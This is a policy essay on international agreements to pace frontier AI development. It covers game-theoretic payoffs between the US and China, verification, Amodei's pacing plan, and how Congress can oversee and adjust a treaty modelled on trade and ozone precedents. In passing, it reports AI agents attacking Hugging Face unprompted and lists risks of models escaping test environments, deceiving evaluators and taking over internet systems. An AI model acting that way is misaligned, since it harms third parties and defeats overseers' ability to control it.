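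Acting first can also change domestic politics. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-damaging chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers then had a reason to want foreign competitors under the same rules, and in 1986 DuPont, the largest of them, endorsed international limits. The Senate approved the protocol by 83 votes to 0. An American cap on AI training might turn companies that now oppose a treaty into supporters of one. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas an AI company limited to 10^26 operations has no obvious substitute for a larger model and might spend its money trying to get the cap repealed instead.

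### The stag hunt

The dispute between Casar and his opponents depends on what each country gains if it races while the other holds back. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a poor but certain meal, but the stag then escapes. Nobody prefers the hare to the stag, so a hunter goes after it only if he expects the others to leave.

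If the United States and China are each deciding whether to pace AI development, the payoffs to the United States might look like this, with the same figures for China when the roles are reversed.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States paces | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that China paces. Pacing then gives the United States an average of

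4p + 0 × (1 − p) = 4p,

and racing gives it

3p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + p.

Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3, where p is the chance that the other country paces. An American president who put the chance of China pacing at 60% should therefore race, even though both countries would be better off pacing together. The Chinese leadership faces the same calculation, so both may race because each expects the other to.

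Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner would dominate the world. Racing then has an expected value of 5p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Pacing is at least as good only if 4p ≥ 2 + 3p, or p ≥ 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a president who was certain that China would pace would do better by racing, since 5 is more than 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone cannot solve.

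Casar seems to think that a country gains very little by racing alone. He told the summit that AI is like a car speeding towards a cliff, and that whoever wins the race goes over the edge. If racing alone were worth only 2, the same as when both race, the United States should pace whenever p is at least 1/2. His argument about distillation concerns the value of pacing alone, which is 0 in the table. If Chinese companies depend on American models, China can't pull far ahead while America pauses. Raising that 0 to 1, with the other figures as in the table, also lowers the required probability to 1/2.

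Trump's statements fit the version in which racing alone is worth 5. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Guthrie instead objects because he doubts that China would reciprocate. Someone with his view could accept a pact if there were good evidence that China was keeping to it, but someone who values winning more than safety for both sides would still want to race.

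Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks the second group to explain what the lead would be in and how it would produce military dominance. Drones need factories, minerals and trained engineers as well as AI, and a country with the best model in September may lose its lead by October. He accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he thinks people who fear a Chinese lead have asserted the danger more than they have shown it, and much of the case for a payoff of 5 does rest on assertion. That case would be stronger if AI soon sped up its own development so much that a lead of a few months became permanent, but the leader would then also have the least time to make its systems safe.

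### What verification changes

In the stag hunt, verification works by raising p. It can also help when racing alone pays 5, because a country caught racing soon enough doesn't get to race alone. Suppose inspectors detect a cheater with probability d, and the other side then resumes racing, so that the cheater gets 2 instead of 5. Cheating on a partner that paces pays on average

5 × (1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d.

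This is less than 4 when d is above 1/3. At d = 2/3 it is 3, the figure in the original table. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation. Wagman, a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible and would instead aim to make cheating detectable and its consequences bad enough that complying is the rational choice. However, the calculation assumes that the honest side finds out in time to catch up, which may not hold if AI development is accelerating.

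Inspectors' chances of catching cheating depend on what the pact limits. The 1963 test ban allowed underground explosions because foreign instruments could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express applies this comparison to a speed limit on self-improvement, pointing out that a data centre where a model is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering users' questions. Inspectors could count chips more easily, but to measure speed they would need access inside the laboratories. China's current rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing role there, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but officials in Washington would be very unlikely to accept their word. However, a Chinese standards committee has issued guidance that names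 models escaping from test environments, deceiving evaluators and improving themselves as risks, so the two governments' lists of risks at least partly overlap.

The table also assumes that both countries would rather pace together than race alone. If China valued joint pacing at 2.5 and racing alone at 3, it would race whatever the United States did, and evidence of American restraint would not change its decision. Chan (2026) reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and policymakers think runaway self-improvement is still far off, partly because they have less computing power. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, China takes the risks seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Its foreign ministry dismissed the September calls for pacing as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer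 (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, expect that China's position could change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) add that China will not sign a pact that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States prepare to threaten China with trade restrictions, so that racing becomes less attractive than a deal that binds both countries. Such a threat would change the payoffs, which reassurance can't do. But China could respond with restrictions of its own, as it did in 2025 with rare-earth minerals that American manufacturers need.

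### The employees' petition and "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Some employees of frontier AI companies want to prepare for a slowdown without yet deciding on one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. By mid-September the letter had nearly 1,400 signatures. According to IFP, it claims that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace would be a good way to address those risks.

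The request partly avoids the dispute over who moves first, because a government can pay for better verification without slowing any company down. Guthrie could support the request without trusting China. The signatories also know more than outsiders about how far automation has gone, though nobody elected them and they are not a representative sample even of AI researchers.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, sets out a three-step plan that starts with the companies. Amodei writes that he came to support slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development over the summer, and because a large group of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without anybody asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

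- Each frontier company lets in outside evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to do. Amodei asked governments to require this of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law may forbid rivals to agree on such limits, so governments would have to help.
- The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons up to a full pause.

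Amodei says the steps don't have to come strictly in this order. By late November, according to Amodei, evaluators had started work at Anthropic. The other steps depend on governments, and Leicht thought Congress was unlikely to act in time.

In the middle step, Amodei would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, a limit that Shultz (2026) complains about in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. But Amodei's essay also says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. With a lead of six to twelve months, democracies acting alone would gain at most one year, the low end of what he wants, and only by using up their whole lead.

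Amodei's legislative proposals run into the same limit. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, enough to use up the American lead if each wait delayed progress by its full length. The actual delay would be shorter, since people and older models could keep working during the waits.

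Amodei wants to enlarge the American lead by keeping advanced chips from China, cracking down on distillation and improving security at the laboratories. In the stag hunt, these measures mean the United States loses less by pacing alone, so it needs less confidence that China will also pace before it slows down. They may also make China less willing to pace. Bauschard warns that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out, and Shultz thinks Amodei is inflaming relations with the country whose cooperation matters most. Amodei knows the last step is difficult, and TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he calls an agreed global pause unlikely.

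The American lead gives Casar's approach a limited chance, because the United States could slow down for several months without falling behind and see whether China responded. This would work much better with a pause that officials could end quickly than with a ban that only another act of Congress could repeal. Somebody would also have to measure the lead honestly, and Chan already describes the best Chinese models as nearly as powerful as the American ones.

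Altman and Elon Musk, whose company builds the Grok models, endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. According to The New Indian Express, however, Musk and the heads of Meta and Nvidia had telephoned Trump in August to stop a proposed industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the three leading laboratories. The article points out that endorsing a slowdown commits a company to nothing if nobody names a rate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. In Putnam's terms, industry support would widen the American win-set, but the companies would expect to influence the terms in return.

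### A coalition of democracies

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei had proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share chips among its members and restrict access for adversaries. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an article for the Toda Peace Institute, replies that the dangers Amodei describes extend beyond the coalition. A pathogen designed with AI could kill people anywhere. Inspectors need to see where the danger is, which may be outside the coalition, and countries that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to obey them. Ryan notes that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world just once, as a possible recipient of benefits, although poor countries are among the most exposed.

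He adds that exclusion harms democracies more than it would harm other governments, because democracies justify their authority by the principle that people should share in making the rules that govern them. He proposes starting a UN process on verification and giving the most exposed states a central role in setting testing standards.

A coalition's membership matters a great deal. The G7 countries have a little under a tenth of the world's population, and adding India would nearly triple that. The New Indian Express article, written from India, observes that every measure Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow any other country trying to catch up. A coalition that counted India as a democracy but denied it the best chips would be hard to defend on democratic grounds.

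Amodei's strongest reply is that members of any narrow pact may limit their own companies without outsiders' permission. Democracies also have most of the world's AI computing power, so they can do a lot before anyone else agrees. In an earlier essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies have to stay ahead to shape the rules at all. Ryan himself raises a difficulty for broad participation. Governments negotiated for years over inspections for biological weapons until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. He concludes from this that work on verification should begin early, but it could also be a reason to begin with fewer governments.

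These replies justify the limits a coalition places on itself better than those it places on others. The September essay partly answers Ryan by adding a step for agreements with China. It offers much less to a country such as Kenya, which is unlikely to help found the coalition and isn't a rival whose consent the democracies need.

Amodei told CBS News that a combination of elected governments might oversee AI, which raises the same questions about membership. He called this "the work of years" and stopped short of agreeing to hand the technology over. Lovely points out that Amodei has also written that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as next year, so it might arrive before the oversight does. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) objects to such oversight because foreign governments aren't bound by the US Constitution and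 might import restrictions on speech. A pact would largely avoid that problem if it covered only training operations and not what models may say.

### Whether to build it at all

Lovely's deeper objection is that every step of Amodei's plan assumes companies will go on building more powerful systems, even though Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would give it time to deliberate. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who was the first to develop nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having some say in their use.

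Amodei answers, as he does to a complete ban, that other countries would build the technology anyway. In his November essay, he calls even a pause infeasible and undesirable, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The argument about other countries is serious, and is another instance of the stag hunt. But it's an argument about how the public should vote, and a company that uses it to justify going ahead has made the decision for the public. The promise to stop also leaves Anthropic to judge whether AI can be built safely.

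Another reply is that voters have already had some say. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump won. But people who voted for him because of prices or immigration did not thereby approve superintelligence, which few candidates discussed that year. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI again says that democratic processes should decide, this time about the pace of AI. That is a narrower question than whether to build superintelligence. The Sanders–Casar bill would put the broader question to Congress, but neither chamber has voted on the bill.

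## Designs that join domestic authority to an international agreement

If Congress voted to limit AI, the president's negotiators would still have to do the bargaining with China. Legislatures have faced the same difficulty with trade, nuclear weapons and pollution, and they have found several ways to keep some control over agreements they don't negotiate themselves. Most of these methods were designed for subjects that change much more slowly than AI.

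### A mandate and seats at the talks

A legislature can vote on what it wants before talks begin. Under US trade promotion authority, which dates in its modern form from 1974, Congress sets objectives for trade agreements and promises a quick vote on the result. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022), the president must make progress on the objectives and consult Congress throughout. In return, committees can't hold back the bill that carries out the agreement, and members vote yes or no without amendments. Because debate has a time limit, opponents in the Senate can't block the bill by prolonging it, and a simple majority is enough to pass it.

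By the end of 2022, Congress had approved every agreement that presidents submitted under these rules. The rules covered all but one of the 17 trade agreements Congress has approved since 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority*. Members still had influence, and made administrations renegotiate parts of several agreements before voting on them. Each house can also change its own rules. In April 2008, the House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadline for voting on an agreement with Colombia, which Congress did not approve until 2011.

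A mandate to negotiate an AI cap would move the hardest vote to the start. As an ordinary bill, the mandate would need 60 senators to end debate, but the finished agreement would need only a majority. Some senators might find it easier to support talks than a particular cap. Chinese negotiators would also know that Congress could reject the text but not rewrite it.

The trade procedure is too slow to copy unchanged. The 2015 version required 90 days' notice before talks began and another 90 before the president signed. If METR's trend continued, the length of task AI can complete would roughly triple during those 180 days. Its negotiating objectives were also public. If Congress announced that it would accept a cap as low as 10^26 operations, Chinese negotiators who wanted a low cap would have no reason to agree to a higher one. Congress should probably publish its aims, such as inspection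 rights, and put only the numbers in a classified annex.

A mandate also constrains a president only if the president wants the quick vote. The last mandate expired in July 2021, and Joe Biden's administration did not ask for another. It pursued narrower trade deals that it thought it could make without Congress, although the Senate Finance Committee insisted on approving them.

Legislators can also watch the talks. In January 1985 the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, Bob Dole and Robert Byrd, appointed ten senators, five from each party, to observe nuclear negotiations with the Soviet Union. *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), from Dole's office, quotes Byrd as expecting that senators' informal reactions would help the negotiators before they made final decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate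 Arms Control Observer Group*, the observers questioned American negotiators in confidence, met Soviet delegates informally and reported back to the Senate. Until then most senators had not studied a treaty until the talks ended, and three arms agreements from the 1970s had stalled. Every original member of the group voted for the 1987 missile treaty, and in 1992 the Senate approved a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons by 93 votes to 6.

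It is hard to tell how much the observers contributed, because both parties wanted arms control at the time. A negotiator of the missile treaty recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that the talks did not suit casual involvement by Congress, where interest rose only near the end. The group's successor did much worse with the New START nuclear treaty in 2009 and 2010. Only two senators travelled to observe the talks, and the Federation of American Scientists describes how Jon Kyl, a Republican who opposed the treaty, used the group's meetings to attack it in front of colleagues. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Thoughts on Strengthening Senate Oversight of Nuclear Arms Control* (2013) adds that in the 1980s nobody was in a hurry to vote, which left time to build support.

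Talks on AI would be under time pressure from the start. Their observers should include members of the House, because both chambers have to pass the law that binds companies. They should also include staff with security clearances and technical training. Party leaders would have to decide whether to include opponents. Without them, the group would have little influence on the votes it most needed, but a member who wanted the talks to fail could use the group as Kyl did. Sceptics who have said what would change their minds are probably the best choice.

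### Limits that depend on another country

A statute can make a domestic limit depend on what another state does. Congress might cap training at 10^27 operations now, with the cap falling to 10^26 once an official certified that China was enforcing the same limit and returning to 10^27 if the certification lapsed. Congress could pass such a law before any treaty existed, and American companies would not have to accept the stricter limit alone. Some company leaders have said they would support a slowdown on such terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, cites Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too.

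A limit that depends on other countries' conduct can end by accident if the condition is badly worded. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* contains a rule, first passed by Congress in 1992, that forbids American underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state conducts a test after that date, "at which time the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998. The American ban then ended on its plain wording, although neither country was the main rival Congress had in mind, and no official had to certify anything. The United States still refrained from testing as a matter of policy, but an AI company would be much less likely to keep to a limit that no longer bound it. A clause that ties an AI cap to foreign conduct should therefore name the countries that matter and relax the cap only as far as their conduct requires.

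The official who certifies compliance may also have reasons to ignore the evidence. From 1985 a US law made most aid to Pakistan depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear bomb. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying this even as American intelligence agencies grew more doubtful, because they needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Bush stopped in 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal. A president who wanted a trade deal with Beijing could similarly certify that Chinese data centres were complying with an AI agreement despite doubts, and one who wanted to race China in AI could refuse to certify compliance regardless of the evidence. Congress could reduce both risks by having an independent technical body make the finding and letting the president overrule it only with written reasons.

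Congress would also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that China is complying, and an inspection would catch a violation two times in three and never raise a false alarm. After one clean inspection, the probability of compliance is

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3) = 0.875.

After a second, independent one it is

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/9) ≈ 0.95.

A statute that required 95% confidence would in effect require two clean inspections. But the second adds little if both inspectors visit only the sites China has declared, because both would miss the same secret data centre.

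Other clauses depend on a country's laws rather than its conduct. Sanders's March bill on data centres would restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Officials can read another country's laws much more easily than inspect its computers, but a government may pass a comparable law and not enforce it.

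Better evidence of compliance usually requires more intrusive inspection. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this as a trade-off between security and transparency, because monitoring strong enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets. IFP recommends that the US government help build a data centre designed for verification and use its dialogue with China to prepare the methods. Until methods like these work, a certifier would have to rely heavily on intelligence that it could not publish.

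### Changing a threshold without a new treaty

In the Montreal Protocol, a change to the limits on a chemical that the treaty already covers is an "adjustment". The current procedure, in UNEP's *Article 2* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), works as follows:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the technology and the costs.
2. The secretariat sends any proposed change to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
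3. At the meeting, the parties try to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote. The change needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The UN secretary-general, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every party. The change binds all of them six months later, unless the decision sets a different date.

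UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes agreed at seven meetings, and the parties appear never to have needed a vote to adopt them. A government that opposes an adjustment can avoid being bound by it only by leaving the protocol, which requires a year's notice.

To cover a new chemical, the parties need an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016 they met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed on an amendment to phase down a group of refrigerants. It took effect on 1 January 2019, according to the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), but the US Senate did not approve it until September 2022. Under a similar agreement on AI, governments could lower a cap on training operations by adjustment, but they might need an amendment to limit computing used after training if developers began to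 get most of their gains from it.

Even an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol is slow compared with AI progress. According to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996), the parties adopted one on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996. Counting the six months' notice required before adoption, the process took at least 14 months. If METR's trend held, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow about fifteenfold in that time.

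The voting rule also needs care. In the ozone treaty's original 1987 text, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. If an AI treaty copied this rule but counted computing capacity, the United States, with roughly 75% of the world's total, could block any change alone, while China, with about 15%, could not. The ozone treaty's parties later replaced the consumption test with majorities in two groups of countries, which works less well if one group is very small. If only the United States and China counted as frontier states, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto.

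### What a fast change costs at home

The US Senate doesn't vote when the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjust a limit, because Congress consented in advance in 1990, when it defined the protocol in American law to include later adjustments. If the parties speed up a phase-out, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must by law issue matching rules after public comment. This domestic step can take longer than the international one. In September 2007 the parties sped up the phase-out of one group of chemicals, and the EPA finished the American rule in December 2009, about two weeks before the new limit applied.

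Congress has also withdrawn some of this consent. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop making and using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, with exceptions for uses they considered critical. The next year Congress told the EPA to phase out methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the treaty's timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998. Farmers had few good substitutes for the pesticide. AI companies would very likely ask for a similar freeze as soon as an adjustment threatened a training run they had already paid for.

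American judges have been wary of letting foreign governments change US law. In 2004 the parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes of methyl bromide for critical uses, with conditions about using up old stocks first. An environmental group sued the EPA for ignoring the conditions. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Randolph (2006) ruled for a federal appeals court that the conditions were political commitments, which governments could enforce by negotiation but American courts could not. He wrote that if the members of a treaty to save fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think they had changed American law. Cotter (2008) argues that the ruling itself violates the separation of powers.

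The case concerned decisions about exceptions. It did not concern formal adjustments, which Congress had expressly written into the statute. But Randolph also warned that treating such decisions as law could unconstitutionally give lawmaking power to an international body, and a company would surely make that argument if a treaty council lowered a cap on AI training. The safest answer is for an American official to make the change under a statute, within a range that Congress has already approved.

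Congress would then have voted on the range but not on each change within it. Members who approved a range from 10^26 to 10^28 operations might never have voted for a cap of 10^26 on its own. This loss of consent grows as the range widens. One remedy is to let an urgent change take effect quickly but expire unless both houses vote to keep it.

Scher and colleagues would speed up changes to the agreement mainly by limiting how many governments have to approve them, starting with just the United States and China. That would probably be faster, but the other countries that joined would have no influence over the agreement's most important number.

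### After the agreement takes effect

Legislatures can ask for regular reports and for a chance to end an agreement. For example, the trade agreement among the United States, Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, has an unusual clause under which it expires in 2036 unless all three governments agree to extend it. The governments had to hold a first review in July 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) reports that Canada and Mexico wanted to extend the agreement but the United States refused to extend it in its current form. The agreement remains in force, and the three governments must now review it every year.

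The law that carries out this agreement requires the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, to report to two committees of Congress at least 180 days before such a review. Greer did so in closed briefings in December 2025, although some members wanted a written report. Extending the agreement requires only written confirmation from each head of government, so the clause gave the president more leverage than it gave Congress. An AI law should require written reports, with a public version, and specify who votes on renewal.

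A 1994 law lets Congress vote on leaving the World Trade Organization. The executive reports on American membership every five years, and any member of Congress can then propose withdrawal. The House rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. Membership continues unless Congress acts, so a few opponents can't end it by blocking a vote. Five years would be too long between reviews of an AI agreement, but Congress could hold a similar vote every year.

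Some countries require a vote in the legislature before the government can leave a treaty. In October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice that it was leaving the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled the following February that the notice was invalid because parliament had not approved it, and the government withdrew it in March. A US law on an AI agreement could likewise require a vote in Congress to leave, but let the president suspend the cap on AI capability for 60 days if inspectors confirmed that a rival had violated it.

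Legislators from several countries can also supervise an agreement together. The Council of Europe's assembly, whose 306 members come from national parliaments, elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights from shortlists of three that governments submit. An assembly for an AI agreement could choose the chief inspector in the same way.

The European assembly has also shown how much pressure a large member can apply. In 2014 it suspended the Russian members' voting rights after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, and two years later the assembly voted 118 to 62 to change its rules so that the Russians could return. The United States or China could put far more pressure on an AI assembly. Funding that assembly through a fixed fee on large data centres would at least make it harder for one government to cut off the money.

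### One design from start to finish

Suppose the United States and China want to cap training runs, and other countries may join. The following design is an illustration with invented numbers, and neither government has proposed anything like it.

In one design, Congress authorises the president to negotiate a cap between 10^26 and 10^28 operations, with inspections. It promises to vote on the finished text within 30 days, without amendments or a filibuster. The mandate expires after 18 months. In China, the Communist Party's leadership sets the instructions for the country's negotiators.

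The president's negotiators work with eight observers from Congress, four from each chamber and four from each party. The two governments publish a draft, give other countries 60 days to respond, and then settle on 10^27 operations.

**Approval.** Both houses of Congress approve the agreement by simple majority and the president signs the bill. China's Standing Committee ratifies it.

**The implementing law.** The same American bill forbids companies to exceed the cap, sets penalties and pays for inspectors. The commerce secretary writes the detailed rules, and a simple default applies until those rules are ready. Citizens may sue to enforce the cap. In the methyl bromide case, the court let the environmental group sue because, on the EPA's figures, its members faced an added lifetime skin cancer risk of about 1 in 129,000. People suing over AI would find it much harder to put a number on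 their risk.

A year later, an international panel of experts finds that better training methods have reduced the computing needed for a dangerous ability by three-quarters. Within 14 days, the agreement's members vote to lower the cap to 2.5×10^26. Two-thirds of them must approve the change, including a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of the other states. The US commerce secretary then has 16 days to check the evidence and lower the American cap, which the statute allows within the range Congress originally set. Because the change is urgent, public comment comes afterwards. The lower American cap lapses after 120 days unless both houses of Congress vote to keep it.

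On METR's trend, the length of task AI can complete would grow by about a fifth in those 30 days, and about fifteenfold in the time an adjustment takes under the Montreal Protocol. The secretary might refuse to act, which would leave the United States in breach of the agreement. Congress could require a written explanation, but an American official must be free to refuse if American law is to stay under American control.

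Before the cap can be raised, the panel reports on whether developers can build larger systems safely, and a citizens' assembly drawn from the member countries advises on how much risk is acceptable. The members must approve the change by the same double majority, and then both houses of Congress vote on it. If both houses approve, the cap doubles every six months, starting six months after the vote, though the panel can halt the increases. A cap of 10^27 would pass 10^28 two years after the vote.

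In the table, 2 means a step clearly meets a test, 1 that it partly does, and 0 that it fails. The scores for authorisation and accountability cover only the American side, while those for inclusion cover everyone the cap affects. All the scores are judgements, and readers who weigh the tests differently will disagree with some.

| Step | Who decides | Authorisation | Inclusion | Accountability | Competence | Reversibility |
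|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Congress and the president; China's leadership | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Talks | Both governments' negotiators | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Approval | Congress and the president; China's Standing Committee | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Implementing law | Congress, then the commerce secretary | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Urgent change | The agreement's members, then the commerce secretary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
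| Lifting the cap | The agreement's members, then Congress and China's leadership | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The design does worst on inclusion. Other countries can comment on the draft and vote on changes once they join, but the United States and China choose the original cap. Chinese citizens have no effective vote at any step.

The urgent change scores well on competence and reversibility because experts start it and it expires automatically. It scores only 1 on authorisation and accountability because Congress approved the range but not the new number. The decision to lift the cap scores 0 on reversibility because a dangerous model may be impossible to recall. Raising the cap in stages, however, gives people a chance to notice problems in a slightly larger system before anyone builds a much larger one.

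### What two critics would change

A critic who puts speed first would object that Congress could take a year on the mandate alone. If METR's trend continued, the length of task AI can complete would grow about tenfold in that time. The critic would want the two leaders to make a political commitment immediately, covering government laboratories and any companies willing to join, and ask Congress for a law later. Under this plan, a council of two could change the cap within 72 hours, and emergency limits would last a year instead of 120 days. These changes might be justified if dangerous systems are only months away. But the approval step's score for authorisation would fall from 2 to 0, private companies could refuse to comply, and the next president could drop the arrangement.

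Someone who favours wider inclusion would bring in the countries missing from the talks, including states with weak hospitals and poor computer security. These countries would help draft the text, as non-nuclear states did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would get a schedule for receiving medical and scientific models, and their legislators would sit in the assembly that elects the chief inspector. The citizens' assembly would set the acceptable level of risk instead of advising on it. These changes would raise the inclusion scores and give more countries a reason to comply. However, more governments could also delay the agreement, and talks among 100 countries could easily outlast the American lead over China.

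Some of these changes could be combined. The United States and China could start with a commitment that expired after 12 months, while a larger group negotiated the permanent agreement. The deadline would give both countries a reason to take the wider talks seriously, but either could end the limit by stalling them.
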